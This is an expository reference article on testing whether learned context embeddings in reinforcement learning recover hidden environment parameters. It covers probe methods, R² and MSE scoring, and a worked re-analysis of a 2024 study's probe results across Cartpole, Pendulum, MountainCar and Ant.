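# Testing whether learned embeddings recover the true parameters of an environment

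## Hidden parameters, learned embeddings and probes

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible in an environment, usually a simulated one. An agent trained on only one version of the environment often fails when a physical property changes, such as the weight of a load or the grip of a floor. Researchers therefore train agents on many versions, and do the same with world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change in response to an agent's actions. Often the agent or world model is not given the value of the changing property. Instead, one of its components compresses the last few moments of experience into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, which researchers hope captures whatever distinguishes the current version. Whoever runs the simulator knows the true mass or friction in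 every run, so they can test this by trying to predict that value from the embedding.

### Environments with a hidden context

The usual formal description is the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a distribution ρ of starting states, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, added a context c, a hidden quantity that stays constant throughout an episode (one run from start to finish). Each context selects its own process:

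M(c) = (S, A, T_c, R_c, ρ_c)

All versions have the same states and actions. The environment's response to actions varies with c, and the reward and starting point may too. The motivating case was a website whose visitors differ in age and gender, but the definition suits robots just as well. Hallak and colleagues preferred this definition to making c part of the state, because a context never changes mid-episode and the enlarged process would split into parts with no path between them. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the "hidden-parameter MDP" of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris as a similar formalism.

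A pendulum of unknown length makes a convenient example. The agent applies a torque at the pivot and has to swing a rod up and balance it. The state is the rod's angle and angular velocity, the action is the torque, and the context is the length. *CARL* (2021), a benchmark library for this kind of work, lets the experimenter set the pendulum's length, mass and gravity, among other features. The equation of motion stays the same across instances, as *Hyperparameters in Contextual RL are Highly Situational* (2022) points out, and only the numbers in it change. For a uniform rod of mass m and length l, at angle θ from upright, under gravity g and torque u, it reads:

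angular acceleration = (3g / 2l) · sin θ + 3u / (m l²)

Suppose two rods, 1 m and 0.5 m long, are in the same state, at rest 30 degrees from upright, with no torque applied. With g rounded to 10, the long rod accelerates at 7.5 radians per second squared and the short one at 15. After 0.05 seconds, the long rod is turning at about 0.375 radians per second and the short one at about 0.75. The length therefore can't be inferred from a single state, but it can be inferred from a state, an action and the next state. The same holds for robot arms with unknown payloads, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study in *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics*. Two arms in the same posture can respond differently to the same torque because their payloads differ.

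The formalism also distinguishes two kinds of generalisation, interpolation and extrapolation. The experimenter draws contexts from one distribution for training and from another for evaluation. If the training lengths run from 0.5 to 1.5 m, a test on an unseen length of 0.9 m is interpolation and a test on 2.5 m is extrapolation. If mass is also hidden, a test can be interpolation in length and extrapolation in mass, or the reverse. Both terms apply to the agent's performance and, separately, to attempts to read the length from the embedding.

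### How a context encoder learns

The context encoder, written ψ here, produces the embedding z from a short history of transitions, each a triple of state, action and next state. The encoder of Lee and colleagues, for example, compresses 252 numbers into four. Those 252 numbers are joint positions, velocities and torques over 12 control steps, or about a quarter of a second.

One way to train an encoder is through prediction. A second network D receives the current state, the action and the embedding, and outputs a guess at the next state. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce

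‖ s′ − D(s, a, z) ‖²

averaged over the data. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, train their encoder on a loss of this form, with an added term that ties the embedding to the state of a larger world model. It is easy to see why length should end up in z. Angle, velocity and torque do not determine what the pendulum does next, so without help from z the best D can manage is a compromise between long rods and short ones. If z varies with length in a way D can exploit, the error falls. But this is an indirect pressure. As Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, remark of mass, drag and the like, "The prediction loss never names these quantities."

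The other way to train the encoder is through the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The policy takes the embedding as an input along with the state, and the error signal that improves the policy also updates the encoder's weights. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) favours this route, arguing that an agent facing a new version of the environment without further training needs only the information relevant to its own behaviour. If rods of 1.0 and 1.1 m require the same torques, the policy's loss does not push the encoder to distinguish them, so a later test that finds them blurred in the embedding does not show that training failed.

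Under either method, nothing identifies an axis of the embedding as, for example, length in metres. Suppose one encoder outputs z = l and another outputs z = 2 − 3l. A network D that first undoes the second encoder's transformation would make the same predictions at the same loss. With several coordinates there are more possibilities, because D can undo any invertible mixing of them. Regularisation and the limits of the networks will favour some versions over others, but they don't label the axes. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) restates the general result that exact recovery of hidden variables is usually impossible without further assumptions.

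The loss also does not keep other information out of z. Lee and colleagues warn that with prediction losses alone, the context can absorb features of the particular trajectory. They counter this by using the payload's true mass and centre of mass during training to pull together the contexts of similar payloads. The raw numbers in z are therefore little evidence on their own, and researchers have to compare them with the simulator's true values.

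Earlier systems did not face the problem in this form because they estimated the parameters directly. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, trained a network on simulated data to output the true values, minimising the squared error, and fed its estimates to a policy that took the parameters as input. Three time steps of history were enough to estimate quantities such as the friction under a hopping robot or the length of a pole on a cart. They checked the estimates by plotting them against the true values. Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, objected that this approach assumes that the relevant parameters are known, needs their true values during training, and poses a very hard estimation problem when observations are few. In their reimplementation on the hopping robot, the mean squared error of the estimates was about 0.00001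 when two parameters varied and about 0.01 when eight did. Their alternative was to let the agent make ten exploratory moves and learn an embedding of them through next-state prediction. On unseen versions of the hopping robot, the resulting policy earned an average reward of 1,303, against 1,033 for explicit estimation. However, an embedding has no true value to compare it with, and their evidence for what it contained was a scatter plot in which similar environments lay near one another.

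### The check, step by step

The now usual check compares the embedding with the true values after training. The experimenter first freezes the encoder's weights so that the test cannot improve the embedding, then runs new episodes with known values of the length l and records the pair (z, l) for each history. The experimenter fits a probe, a separate regression model that predicts l from z, on some of these pairs and uses the rest, the held-out data, only to score it.

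Probes range from linear fits to neural networks. Tan and colleagues use ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, to read mass, drag and stiffness from the internal state of a frozen world model. Ndir and colleagues use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, fit a small neural network for each quantity. Their targets are quantities that change over time, such as angles and velocities, rather than fixed parameters, but the procedure is the same and is described in unusual detail. They collect 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, assign 80% of the episodes to fitting and 20% to scoring without splitting any episode, and compare the error with that of a control with shuffled targets. Keeping episodes whole matters because neighbouring histories in an episode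 are nearly identical.

A single split into training and test sets wastes data, and the score depends on which pairs happen to land in the test set. In k-fold cross-validation, the experimenter divides the pairs into k parts, fits the probe on all but one, scores it on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. The reported score is the average of the k results. With k = 5, each probe is fitted on four fifths of the data.

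Researchers then repeat the whole procedure with other encoders, each trained from a different training seed. The seed is the number that starts the random generator, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The encoders' axes need not agree, so each encoder needs its own probe, and only the scores can sensibly be averaged. Ndir and colleagues average over ten seeds, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider over four, and Tan and colleagues over three.

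Most papers also plot the embeddings, showing each history as a dot coloured by the true parameter. Embeddings with more than two coordinates have to be reduced to two first. Lee and colleagues do this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and their first component increases with payload mass.

### Scoring the probe

Two scores are common. For n held-out pairs with true values cᵢ and predictions ĉᵢ, the mean squared error is

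MSE = (1/n) · Σ (cᵢ − ĉᵢ)²

and the coefficient of determination sets this error against the variance of the true values, that is, their average squared distance from their own mean:

R² = 1 − MSE / Var(c)

Suppose a probe predicts the lengths of five pendulums it was not fitted on.

| True length (m) | Predicted length (m) | Squared error (m²) | Squared distance from the mean (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
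| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The squared errors sum to 0.03 m², so the MSE is 0.006 m². Its square root, about 8 cm, is the typical size of an error. The squared distances from the mean sum to 0.40 m², so the variance is 0.08 m² and R² is 1 − 0.006/0.08 = 0.925. A probe that always predicted the mean, 1.0 m, would have an R² of 0, while one that always predicted 1.5 m would have an MSE of 0.33 m² and an R² of about −3.1.

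MSE is in squared units of the parameter, so the MSE for length cannot be compared with the MSE for mass. Even for length alone, the same five predictions in centimetres give an MSE of 60 cm². R² has no units, but it depends on the spread of the test values. If the probe had made the same five errors on rods spaced evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 m, the variance would have been only 0.005 m² and R² would have been −0.2.

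### What "recovers" can mean

The claim that an embedding recovers a pendulum's length can mean any of three things, each requiring different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a probe can read the parameter from the embedding, which held-out R² measures directly. In the pushing simulation of Tan and colleagues, a world model that received touch signals as input but did not have to predict them gave an R² of −0.01 for an object's stiffness. When the model also had to predict touch, R² was 0.50. These results depend on the type of probe, however, because a linear probe may miss information that a random forest finds.

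Identifiability is the more demanding claim that the embedding equals the true parameters up to a stated class of transformations. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) defines it using the map g from true parameters to observations and the encoder f. The encoder identifies the parameters up to a class G if f applied after g is a member of G. The class might allow only reordering and rescaling of the parameters, or an invertible nonlinear distortion of each one separately, or any invertible linear mixture plus a constant. For a pendulum with unknown length l and mass m, a linear probe scores an R² of 1 on both the embedding (2l, −m) and the embedding (l + m, l − m), even though only in the first does each coordinate represent one physical property. The data also limit what an encoder can identify. If gravity varies too and the agent never applies a torque, the pendulum's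 motion depends on gravity and length only through their ratio, so no encoder can separate the two from the motion alone.

The remaining claim is that the model's predictions or actions depend on the encoded parameter. A parameter can be perfectly readable without affecting either. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state from its full current state and found that a linear probe could read the energy from its hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the component that the probe had identified with its value from another state. The resulting changes in the prediction had a correlation of −0.01 with the difference in energy. Energy is a function of the state, not a hidden context, so the network had little need to use it. Lee and colleagues made a similar swap for a parameter that their model did need, the mass of the arm's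 load. With the arm holding 3 kg, they replaced its context with the average context from 0.1 kg episodes and left the starting state and the torques unchanged. The predicted path drifted upward, as if the load were lighter, and the error rose to 25.8 cm.

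## A worked case: predicting the context from embeddings in four control tasks

In April 2024, Ndir and colleagues published an early example of the complete check, including plots. They mainly wanted to know whether a control agent copes better with unfamiliar versions of an environment if its context encoder learns from the policy's errors instead of from next-state prediction. They used the probe for a supporting question, whether the embeddings capture the true change in the dynamics, and the paper lists among its contributions a demonstration that they "recover the relationship between transition dynamics". The paper reports enough numbers to check that claim for each task, and how well it holds varies a great deal between tasks.

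### Two encoders and four tasks

Both encoders take 20 transitions from one version of the environment. A network with hidden layers of only eight and four units turns each transition into a pair of numbers, and the embedding is the average of the 20 pairs. Averaging discards the order of the transitions, which matters little when the context stays constant.

The older method, "predictive identification", follows a training pipeline by Evans, Thankaraj and Pinto (2022). The encoder and a next-state predictor are first trained together on previously collected trajectories. The encoder's weights then stay fixed while a policy learns with the embedding appended to the state. The new method, "joint context and policy learning", trains the encoder and policy in a single phase, without a predictor. It uses soft actor-critic, which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate future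 reward, and it passes the policy's error signal back into the encoder. For each embedding, the training program draws 20 transitions with the same context from its store of past experience. The program therefore needs a record of which transitions share a context, but the agent never receives the context's value. At evaluation, the encoder uses only transitions from the current episode, and the embedding starts at zero.

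So the methods differ in their training data as well as their objective. The predictive encoder learns from data gathered in advance, according to the notes to the code released by Ndir and colleagues, while the joint encoder learns from the policy's attempts as they improve. A gap between their probe scores could come from either difference.

One property varies in each task:

| Task | Context | Training values | Evaluation values |
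|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: balance a pole on a moving cart | time between successive states (s) | 0.007, 0.012, 0.021, 0.034, 0.057 | 0.002, 0.003, 0.006, 0.009, 0.015, 0.026, 0.043, 0.072, 0.12, 0.2 |
| Pendulum: swing up a rod and balance it | length (m) | 0.07, 0.16, 0.34, 0.73, 1.58 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.22, 0.46, 1, 2.15, 4.64, 10 |
| MountainCar: drive a car out of a valley | power | −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 | −10 to 10 in steps of 2 |
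| Ant: make a four-legged robot walk | torso mass | 25, 35, 45, 55, 65, 75 | 1, then 10 to 100 in steps of 10 |

None of the evaluation values occur in training. In every task, six of them test extrapolation and the other four or five test interpolation. MountainCar is unusual because a negative power reverses the controls, so a push to the right accelerates the car to the left. An agent with no information about the sign of the power cannot tell which way to push.

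For each task and method, Ndir and colleagues trained ten agents with different seeds for 30,000 steps each. That is short for Ant, where episodes can last 1,000 steps, because it allows only 30 full-length episodes, or five for each training mass.

### The probe errors, converted to R²

Ndir and colleagues scored their random forest by 5-fold cross-validation and averaged the MSE over the ten seeds. Joint training gave lower error than the predictive encoder in Cartpole, MountainCar and Ant, and slightly higher error in Pendulum. They concluded that embeddings from joint training generally capture the true changes better, "particularly in more complex environments like Ant and MountainCar".

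The MSEs show which method did better within a task, but not whether either did well, and the paper reports no R². The conversion below, which is this reference's own, divides each MSE by the variance of the evaluation contexts. It assumes that every context value supplied the same number of embeddings. For MountainCar, the eleven powers have a mean of 0 and their squares sum to 440, so the variance is 440/11 = 40. The same calculation gives the other variances.

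| Task | Variance of contexts | MSE, predictive | MSE, joint | R², predictive | R², joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.0038 | 0.0013 | 0.0003 | 1 − 0.0013/0.0038 = 0.66 | 1 − 0.0003/0.0038 = 0.92 |
| Pendulum | 9.26 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 1 − 0.0006/9.26 > 0.999 | 1 − 0.0008/9.26 > 0.999 |
| MountainCar | 40 | 24.89 | 15.86 | 1 − 24.89/40 = 0.38 | 1 − 15.86/40 = 0.60 |
| Ant | 991 | 1,221.84 | 1,107.84 | 1 − 1,221.84/991 = −0.23 | 1 − 1,107.84/991 = −0.12 |

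In Ant, both methods do worse than guessing the mean. The joint encoder's typical error is about 33 on a scale from 1 to 100. Joint training lowered the error by 9%, but the error is still larger than from guessing the mean, which is poor support for the conclusion that the embeddings capture the torso mass.

A fitted model can do worse than always predicting the mean. If the embedding carries little information about the mass, a random forest still fits chance patterns in the sample. Its predictions then scatter around the mean, which adds to the error. An R² slightly below zero is roughly what a forest produces when the embedding carries no information about the mass.

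The case for joint training is stronger in the other two tasks where it had the lower error. It cut the probe's error by about three quarters in Cartpole and about a third in MountainCar. But the typical MountainCar error is still about 4 units of power, enough to confuse a weak forward push with a weak reversed one. The paper doesn't report the spread of these errors over the ten seeds, so it is hard to judge how much of each difference would remain with new seeds.

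The spacing of the rod lengths makes both methods look completely successful on Pendulum, which overstates how well they do. Each evaluation length is about 2.15 times the one before, from 1 cm to 10 m, so the longest rod alone accounts for 71% of the variance. It also dominates the raw MSE. A 1% error on that rod is 10 cm, which, squared and averaged over the ten lengths, adds 0.01/10 = 0.001 to the MSE. That is more than the entire error reported for either method.

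The short rods, by contrast, barely affect the MSE. A probe that predicted the six longest lengths perfectly but output 4.5 cm for each of the four shortest would have squared errors summing to 0.0049, or an MSE of 0.00049. That is lower than either encoder's MSE, even though the probe could not distinguish lengths across a tenfold range. The reported errors therefore show that the lengths of long rods are very easy to read from either embedding, but not how well those of short rods can be read. An MSE computed on the logarithm of length would have given each doubling the same weight.

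Cartpole's time intervals also grow by a constant factor, which has the same effect but milder. The joint encoder's typical error on Cartpole is about 0.017 seconds, which is longer than each of the five shortest intervals in the evaluation set.

Ndir and colleagues also plotted the two coordinates of the embeddings, for MountainCar and Ant in the main text and for further tasks and seeds in an appendix. They interpret the plots as showing that joint training separates the context values better than predictive training. In MountainCar, the probe errors support this interpretation. In Ant, the plots are hard to reconcile with an R² of −0.12, because the forest used the same two coordinates and could not produce a useful estimate of mass. Each plot shows one encoder, while the MSE is an average over ten, so some Ant encoders may be much more informative than others.

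### Which contexts and which folds

The conversion depends on whether the probe's data came from the training contexts, the evaluation contexts or both, and on how the five folds were formed. Ndir and colleagues report neither in the paper. The front page of their public code repository has commands for training the agents and plotting their scores, but none for the random forest or the embedding plots.

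The size of the errors makes it much more likely that the probe used the evaluation contexts than the training contexts, though a mixture of the two sets remains possible. If it had used only the training masses in Ant, every true value would have been between 25 and 75. Always guessing 50 would then give a squared error of at most 625 and an average of 292, so an MSE of 1,222 would be far worse than this constant guess. Similarly, the variance of the training intervals in Cartpole is only 0.00032, a quarter of the predictive encoder's error.

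The folds determine whether the probe is ever tested on a context value missing from its fitting data. By default, *cross_val_score* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, splits regression data into consecutive blocks without shuffling. If the embeddings are sorted by context, each held-out block therefore includes context values that are missing from the fitting data. Every value appears in every fold if the embeddings are in mixed order. It is unknown whether Ndir and colleagues used this function.

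The Pendulum result shows that the random forest must have been fitted on some embeddings of the longest rod, 10 m, each time it was tested on that rod. Each tree predicts an average of context values from its fitting data, so the forest can never predict a value above the largest one it was fitted on. If a fold had held out every embedding of the 10 m rod, the highest possible prediction would have been 4.64 m, and the squared error on that rod would have been at least 28.7. One embedding in ten came from that rod, so the overall MSE would have been at least 2.87, several thousand times the reported figure.

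If the folds were built the same way in all four tasks, the comparison with the variance is fair for Ant, whereas folds that held out whole masses would also have increased the error from guessing the mean. The near-perfect Pendulum score would then show how well the embeddings distinguish ten lengths for which the forest already had labelled examples, but not whether the forest could predict a length it had not seen.

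### Probe errors beside generalisation scores

Ndir and colleagues also measured how well the agents performed in the unfamiliar contexts. They ran each of the ten agents for 20 episodes at every evaluation value and rescaled the reward s:

normalised score = (s − s_random) / (s_default − s_random)

Here s_random is the reward of an agent that acts at random in the same context, and s_default is the reward of an agent trained only on the default version of the environment. A score of 0 means the agent did as well as the random agent, and a score of 1 means it did as well as the default agent. The reported figure is the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores.

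| Task | Method with lower probe error | Interpolation, predictive / joint | Extrapolation, predictive / joint | All values, predictive / joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | joint | 1.04 / 1.05 | 1.01 / 1.09 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
| Pendulum | predictive | 0.47 / 1.01 | −0.48 / −0.03 | −0.10 / 0.38 |
| MountainCar | joint | 0.58 / 0.32 | 0.55 / −0.12 | 0.59 / 0.09 |
| Ant | joint | 0.93 / 1.04 | 0.95 / 1.06 | 0.94 / 1.05 |

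The method with the lower probe error generalises better in Cartpole and Ant but worse in Pendulum and MountainCar. Four tasks are too few to estimate how probe error relates to generalisation, but these results show that the agent whose embedding better predicts the context does not always generalise better.

The two agreements are also weak evidence. In Cartpole, the difference in generalisation is small, and the agent that received no context earned the highest return during training, so the policy seems to have needed little information about the time interval. In Ant, the order agrees, but both probes failed. The joint agent outscored the default agent even at masses it had not seen in training, although the forest could not predict the mass from the joint agent's embedding. Perhaps the embedding held some other feature of the robot's motion that was useful for walking, or perhaps one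 gait worked tolerably well across the whole range of masses.

The result is more striking in Pendulum, where the forest could read length almost perfectly from the predictive encoder's embedding, at least by raw R², yet the agent scored −0.48 in extrapolation, below the random agent. Both can be true because the forest was fitted after training, on embeddings that very probably included those of 10 m rods with their correct lengths, while the policy had learned only from rods of up to 1.58 m. A much longer rod could therefore produce an embedding that was distinctive and easy for the forest to label, but that the policy had never learned to act on. Even within the training range, the predictive agent scored less than half as much as the joint one, so unfamiliar embeddings cannot be the whole explanation.

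The MountainCar results are harder to interpret. During training, the area under the joint agent's reward curve was nearly five times that of the predictive agent (510,677 against 103,512), and the joint agent's embedding was more informative about power. But the joint agent did much worse than the predictive agent on new powers. It may have overfit to the six training values.

The normalisation might also explain the MountainCar reversal. An agent trained at one default power has learned to push in a direction that is wrong for every power of the opposite sign. It could easily do worse there than a random agent, which would make the denominator of the score negative. With invented rewards of −30 for the random agent and −60 for the default agent, an excellent run that earned 90 would score (90 + 30)/(−60 + 30) = −4. The unnormalised rewards could show whether this happened, but the paper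 gives them only as plots. Until someone checks, the MountainCar reversal is weaker evidence than the Pendulum one.

### What happened when the agent received the true context

For comparison, Ndir and colleagues trained agents that received the exact value of the context alongside the state. They described this condition as an upper bound on generalisation because the agents have complete information about what has changed. In MountainCar, the training results were consistent with an upper bound. The agents' reward area was 1,104,599, about twice that of the joint method.

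In Ant, the agent given the true mass did worst. Its reward area during training was −20,673, compared with 57,552 with no context, 53,651 with the predictive encoder and 62,282 with the joint encoder. It also performed substantially worse at evaluation than both agents with learned embeddings. So the agent walked better when given an embedding from which the probe could not recover the mass than when given the mass itself.

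The information itself cannot have been harmful, because a policy is free to ignore an input. The way it entered the network is a more likely cause. The paper mentions no rescaling of the context, and a raw mass of 75 next to joint angles of about 1 can easily disrupt training. All the methods also shared one set of soft actor-critic settings. Biedenkapp (2026), a co-author of the study, notes in *Contextual Intelligence* that appending the context to the state can require vastly different training settings. Ndir and colleagues took the result as support for the finding by Benjamins and colleagues (2023) that direct access to the context does not always help.

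A later comparison casts doubt on the broader suggestion that a learned context can surpass the true one. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained some encoders by next-state prediction and others by policy loss. They trained both kinds alongside the policy and on its own data, which removes one of the differences between the two methods in the 2024 study. They varied gravity, length and mass in Pendulum, separately and together, and ran ten seeds. When only length varied, and with an averaging encoder like that of Ndir and colleagues, the policy-trained version earned an average reward of −271 and the prediction-trained version −396 (closer to zero is better), which agrees with the 2024 ranking for Pendulum. The agent with the true length reached −160. No learned encoder clearly beat the true context in any combination. The closest averaged −382,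 against −384 for the true context, when all three properties varied.

Iannotta and colleagues then used a real robot arm to push a box across a table, and the ranking changed. When the box's mass, friction and centre of mass all varied, policies with a prediction-trained encoder succeeded in 48% of attempts on average, compared with 31% for those with a policy-trained encoder, though one of the three training runs behind the 31% had failed even in simulation. Policies with an encoder trained to output the true parameters succeeded in 33% of attempts, about the same as the 32% for a policy with no context.

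## The view that a simple probe on held-out data shows recovery

Many researchers take a good held-out score from a simple probe as enough to show that an embedding has recovered a parameter, because a simple probe can do little of the calculation itself. When no torque acts on the pendulum, the equation of motion gives the rod's length as l = 3g · sin θ / 2α, where α is the angular acceleration. A linear function of the recorded angles and velocities cannot perform this division, so if a linear function of the embedding gives the right length for rods in new episodes, the encoder must have done most of the calculation.

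The argument relies on every part of the check. The encoder is frozen, so fitting the probe cannot improve it. A simple probe cannot work out the length from an embedding that merely stores the raw history, and testing on new episodes prevents the probe from scoring well by memorising. Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, trained an encoder on videos of a pendulum and used two probes to read the angle and angular velocity from its embeddings. They deliberately limited both probes because a powerful supervised model might reconstruct the values by itself. But simplicity is a matter of degree, and what a good score implies depends on the probe.

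### What success with each kind of probe implies

The simplest common choice is ridge regression. Given embeddings zᵢ with known contexts cᵢ, it finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σ (cᵢ − w · zᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights. If we first shift all the data to have mean zero, the solution is w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀc, where each row of Z is one embedding, c lists the contexts and I is the identity matrix. For an embedding with one coordinate, this reduces to w = Σzᵢcᵢ / (Σzᵢ² + λ). Suppose λ = 1. If the coordinate varies a lot, with Σz² = 100 and Σzc = 50, the penalty only lowers the weight from 0.50 to 0.495. If it hardly varies, with Σz² = 0.01 and Σzc = 0.05 by chance, the weight falls from 5 to about 0.05.

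Long embeddings contain many combinations of coordinates that hardly vary, and without a penalty the probe can put huge weights on them. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (2026) reports strongly negative R² for some quantities when an unpenalised probe read an embedding of 768 numbers. It fixed this by trying several values of the penalty strength λ on a held-out part of the fitting data, as Tan and colleagues also do. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) instead uses no penalty, splits the data into five folds by whole episodes, and reports any R² below −1 as −1. A strongly negative R² may come from an unstable fit, so it is poor evidence that the information is missing. A high ridge score is easier to interpret, because it means that the context increases steadily along one direction of the embedding.

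A small neural network can also fit curved relationships. For an embedding of ten numbers, ridge regression fits 11 values, while a network with one hidden layer of 256 units fits 3,073. If the network predicts the context well, the embedding determines the context at least approximately, but the network may have done part of the calculation. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) uses an intermediate probe for a pendulum. It turns the embedding into 512 nonlinear features with a fixed random map, then fits ridge regression to those features. This probe can represent curves, although it learns only the final linear step.

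Random forests and boosted trees divide the embedding into boxes and predict a constant within each. A forest averages separate trees, while boosting adds small trees in sequence, each fitted to the remaining errors. Trees depend only on the order of the values along each coordinate, so stretching a coordinate unevenly hardly affects them, though it can ruin a linear fit. Success with either method means that different contexts occupy different regions of the embedding, but those regions need not be in any sensible order.

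A probe's score also depends on the number of labelled examples. In *PhyLatent* (2026), ridge probes read the positions of a robot's gripper and a cube from two world models. For the baseline model, R² rose from 0.27 with 1% of the labels to 0.74 with all of them. For the new model, it rose from 0.61 to 0.87 and passed the baseline's best score with 5% of the labels. However, the new model had been trained on related physical quantities, so *PhyLatent* does not treat its probe score as independent validation. It is still useful to report a score from a small labelled sample alongside the usual one, because it indicates how much the probe had to learn from the labels.

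### Why the target's scale matters

A linear probe's score also depends on how the experimenter writes the parameter. The motion of a pendulum with no applied torque depends on gravity g and rod length l only through the ratio g/l, so an encoder might well store 1/l. Suppose it stores 1/l exactly, and the rod lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10 m. The best linear probe then has an R² of 0.34 for l, 0.76 for log l and 1 for 1/l, even though the embedding determines the length exactly.

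Researchers usually have the probe predict the logarithm of a parameter that must be positive and varies by large factors. This keeps the largest values from dominating the score, as the longest rods did in the Pendulum task of Ndir and colleagues. Logarithms also turn products and ratios into sums, which a linear probe can represent. Tan and colleagues predict the logarithms of mass and stiffness but leave drag as it is. An R² for log mass is not comparable with one for mass, and a paper that reports only one does not show whether the probe would have failed on the other.

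A linear probe for an angle should predict its cosine and sine as two separate targets. Wind directions of 359° and 1° are almost the same, but a probe that outputs degrees has to jump by 358 between them. If the embedding places the directions around a circle, as (cos φ, sin φ), a linear probe for φ itself has an R² of only 0.61. With cos φ and sin φ as the targets, R² is 1 for both, and the two predictions together give the angle. Learned embeddings can take this circular shape. The two-number embedding of Martini and colleagues arranged the pendulum's angle around a ring, although training had not used the angle.

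### A drone's payload and a car's lane change

Reale and Russell (2022), in *Learning and Understanding a Disentangled Feature Representation for Hidden Parameters*, applied a very simple readout to a simulated drone carrying an unknown payload. They trained a world model with a memory to predict the drone's next state. During training, they also replaced its memory with the memory from another moment in the same flight and required the predictions to stay accurate. This replacement preserves information about the payload, which is constant throughout a flight, but not passing details. A second network then mapped the memory to an embedding in which the distance between two points matches the average difference between their resulting predictions.

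None of this used the true payload. Reale and Russell then labelled 30 flights and predicted the payload of 100 others from their nearest labelled neighbours in the embedding. This readout has no weights to fit, so it can succeed only if flights with similar payloads already lie close together. The new embedding gave lower errors than an ordinary world model's memory and reached its best accuracy earlier in the flight. The same held when the hidden context was air temperature. Reale and Russell plot the payload errors over time but give no R², so the ranking of the embeddings is clearer than the precision of the best one.

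The hidden parameters also mattered for prediction. When payload was hidden, the world model with memory predicted vertical velocity about five times as accurately as a model without memory, but predicted battery level no better. When temperature was hidden, the largest gain was in battery level, at about eightfold. Encoding both parameters would therefore improve the world model's predictions.

Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, compare linear and nonlinear readout. Their model compresses each of about 44,600 recorded manoeuvres on German highways into ten numbers, and generates new manoeuvres from such numbers. They describe each manoeuvre by twelve physical quantities and predict each quantity from the ten numbers, using ridge regression and a neural network with one hidden layer,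 both scored by 5-fold cross-validation. The gap between the two methods is the neural network's R² minus that of ridge regression.

| Quantity | Ridge R² | Neural R² | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final lateral position | 0.957 | 0.992 | 0.035 |
| Starting speed | 0.941 | 0.977 | 0.036 |
| Change in speed | 0.756 | 0.888 | 0.132 |
| Acceleration in the last phase | 0.235 | 0.498 | 0.263 |
| Duration of the first phase | 0.097 | 0.502 | 0.405 |

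A linear probe alone would have suggested that the embedding contains almost no information about how long the first phase lasts, but the neural probe explained half of the variance in that duration. Both probes scored about zero when the embeddings were replaced with random numbers, so the neural network's flexibility alone does not explain the difference.

Mammen and colleagues interpret a large gap between the linear and neural probe scores as a sign that the information is entangled across coordinates. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) interprets the scores similarly, using the linear probe to test whether information is accessible and the neural probe to test whether it is present at all. A gap can also just mean that some calculation remains to be done. The ten numbers have to be sufficient to redraw the whole manoeuvre, so the length of each phase can be calculated from them. The high scores for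 position and speed are also less impressive than a similar score for a hidden mass would be, because position and speed are already in the encoder's input.

A change to a model can improve its score on one of the two probes and worsen it on the other. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) added a training target to a world model and probed it in several environments. In one, where an agent moves between two rooms, the linear probe's score for position got worse while the neural probe's improved.

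Mammen and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the layers of the network that turns the ten numbers back into a manoeuvre. For starting speed, R² was 0.98 in the first layer, below zero in a middle layer and 0.98 again at the output. The information cannot have vanished and returned, so they concluded that the middle layer stores it in a form that linear probes cannot read. This is doubtful, because a linear probe on the same middle layer recovered the full trajectory with an R² of at least 0.99, and a linear probe on the trajectory recovers starting speed. One linear map followed by another is still linear, so a good linear readout of speed from the middle layer very probably exists. The negative score more likely reflects a poor fit, as with the unpenalised probe on 768 numbers.

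### The case for adapting the model instead

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, object to fixed probes on more basic grounds. Many different quantities may be readable from the same model, and a probe cannot show which ones the model relies on. The score also depends on how the researcher describes the state. In the board game Othello, for example, probes give different results depending on whether discs are labelled as black or white, or as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

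They therefore fine-tune the model, continuing to train all its weights on a small dataset for a new task, and study how it extrapolates. The model should give the same output for two histories that lead to the same state, and usually different outputs for histories that lead to different states. A model that does this across many small tasks has an "inductive bias" towards the true state.

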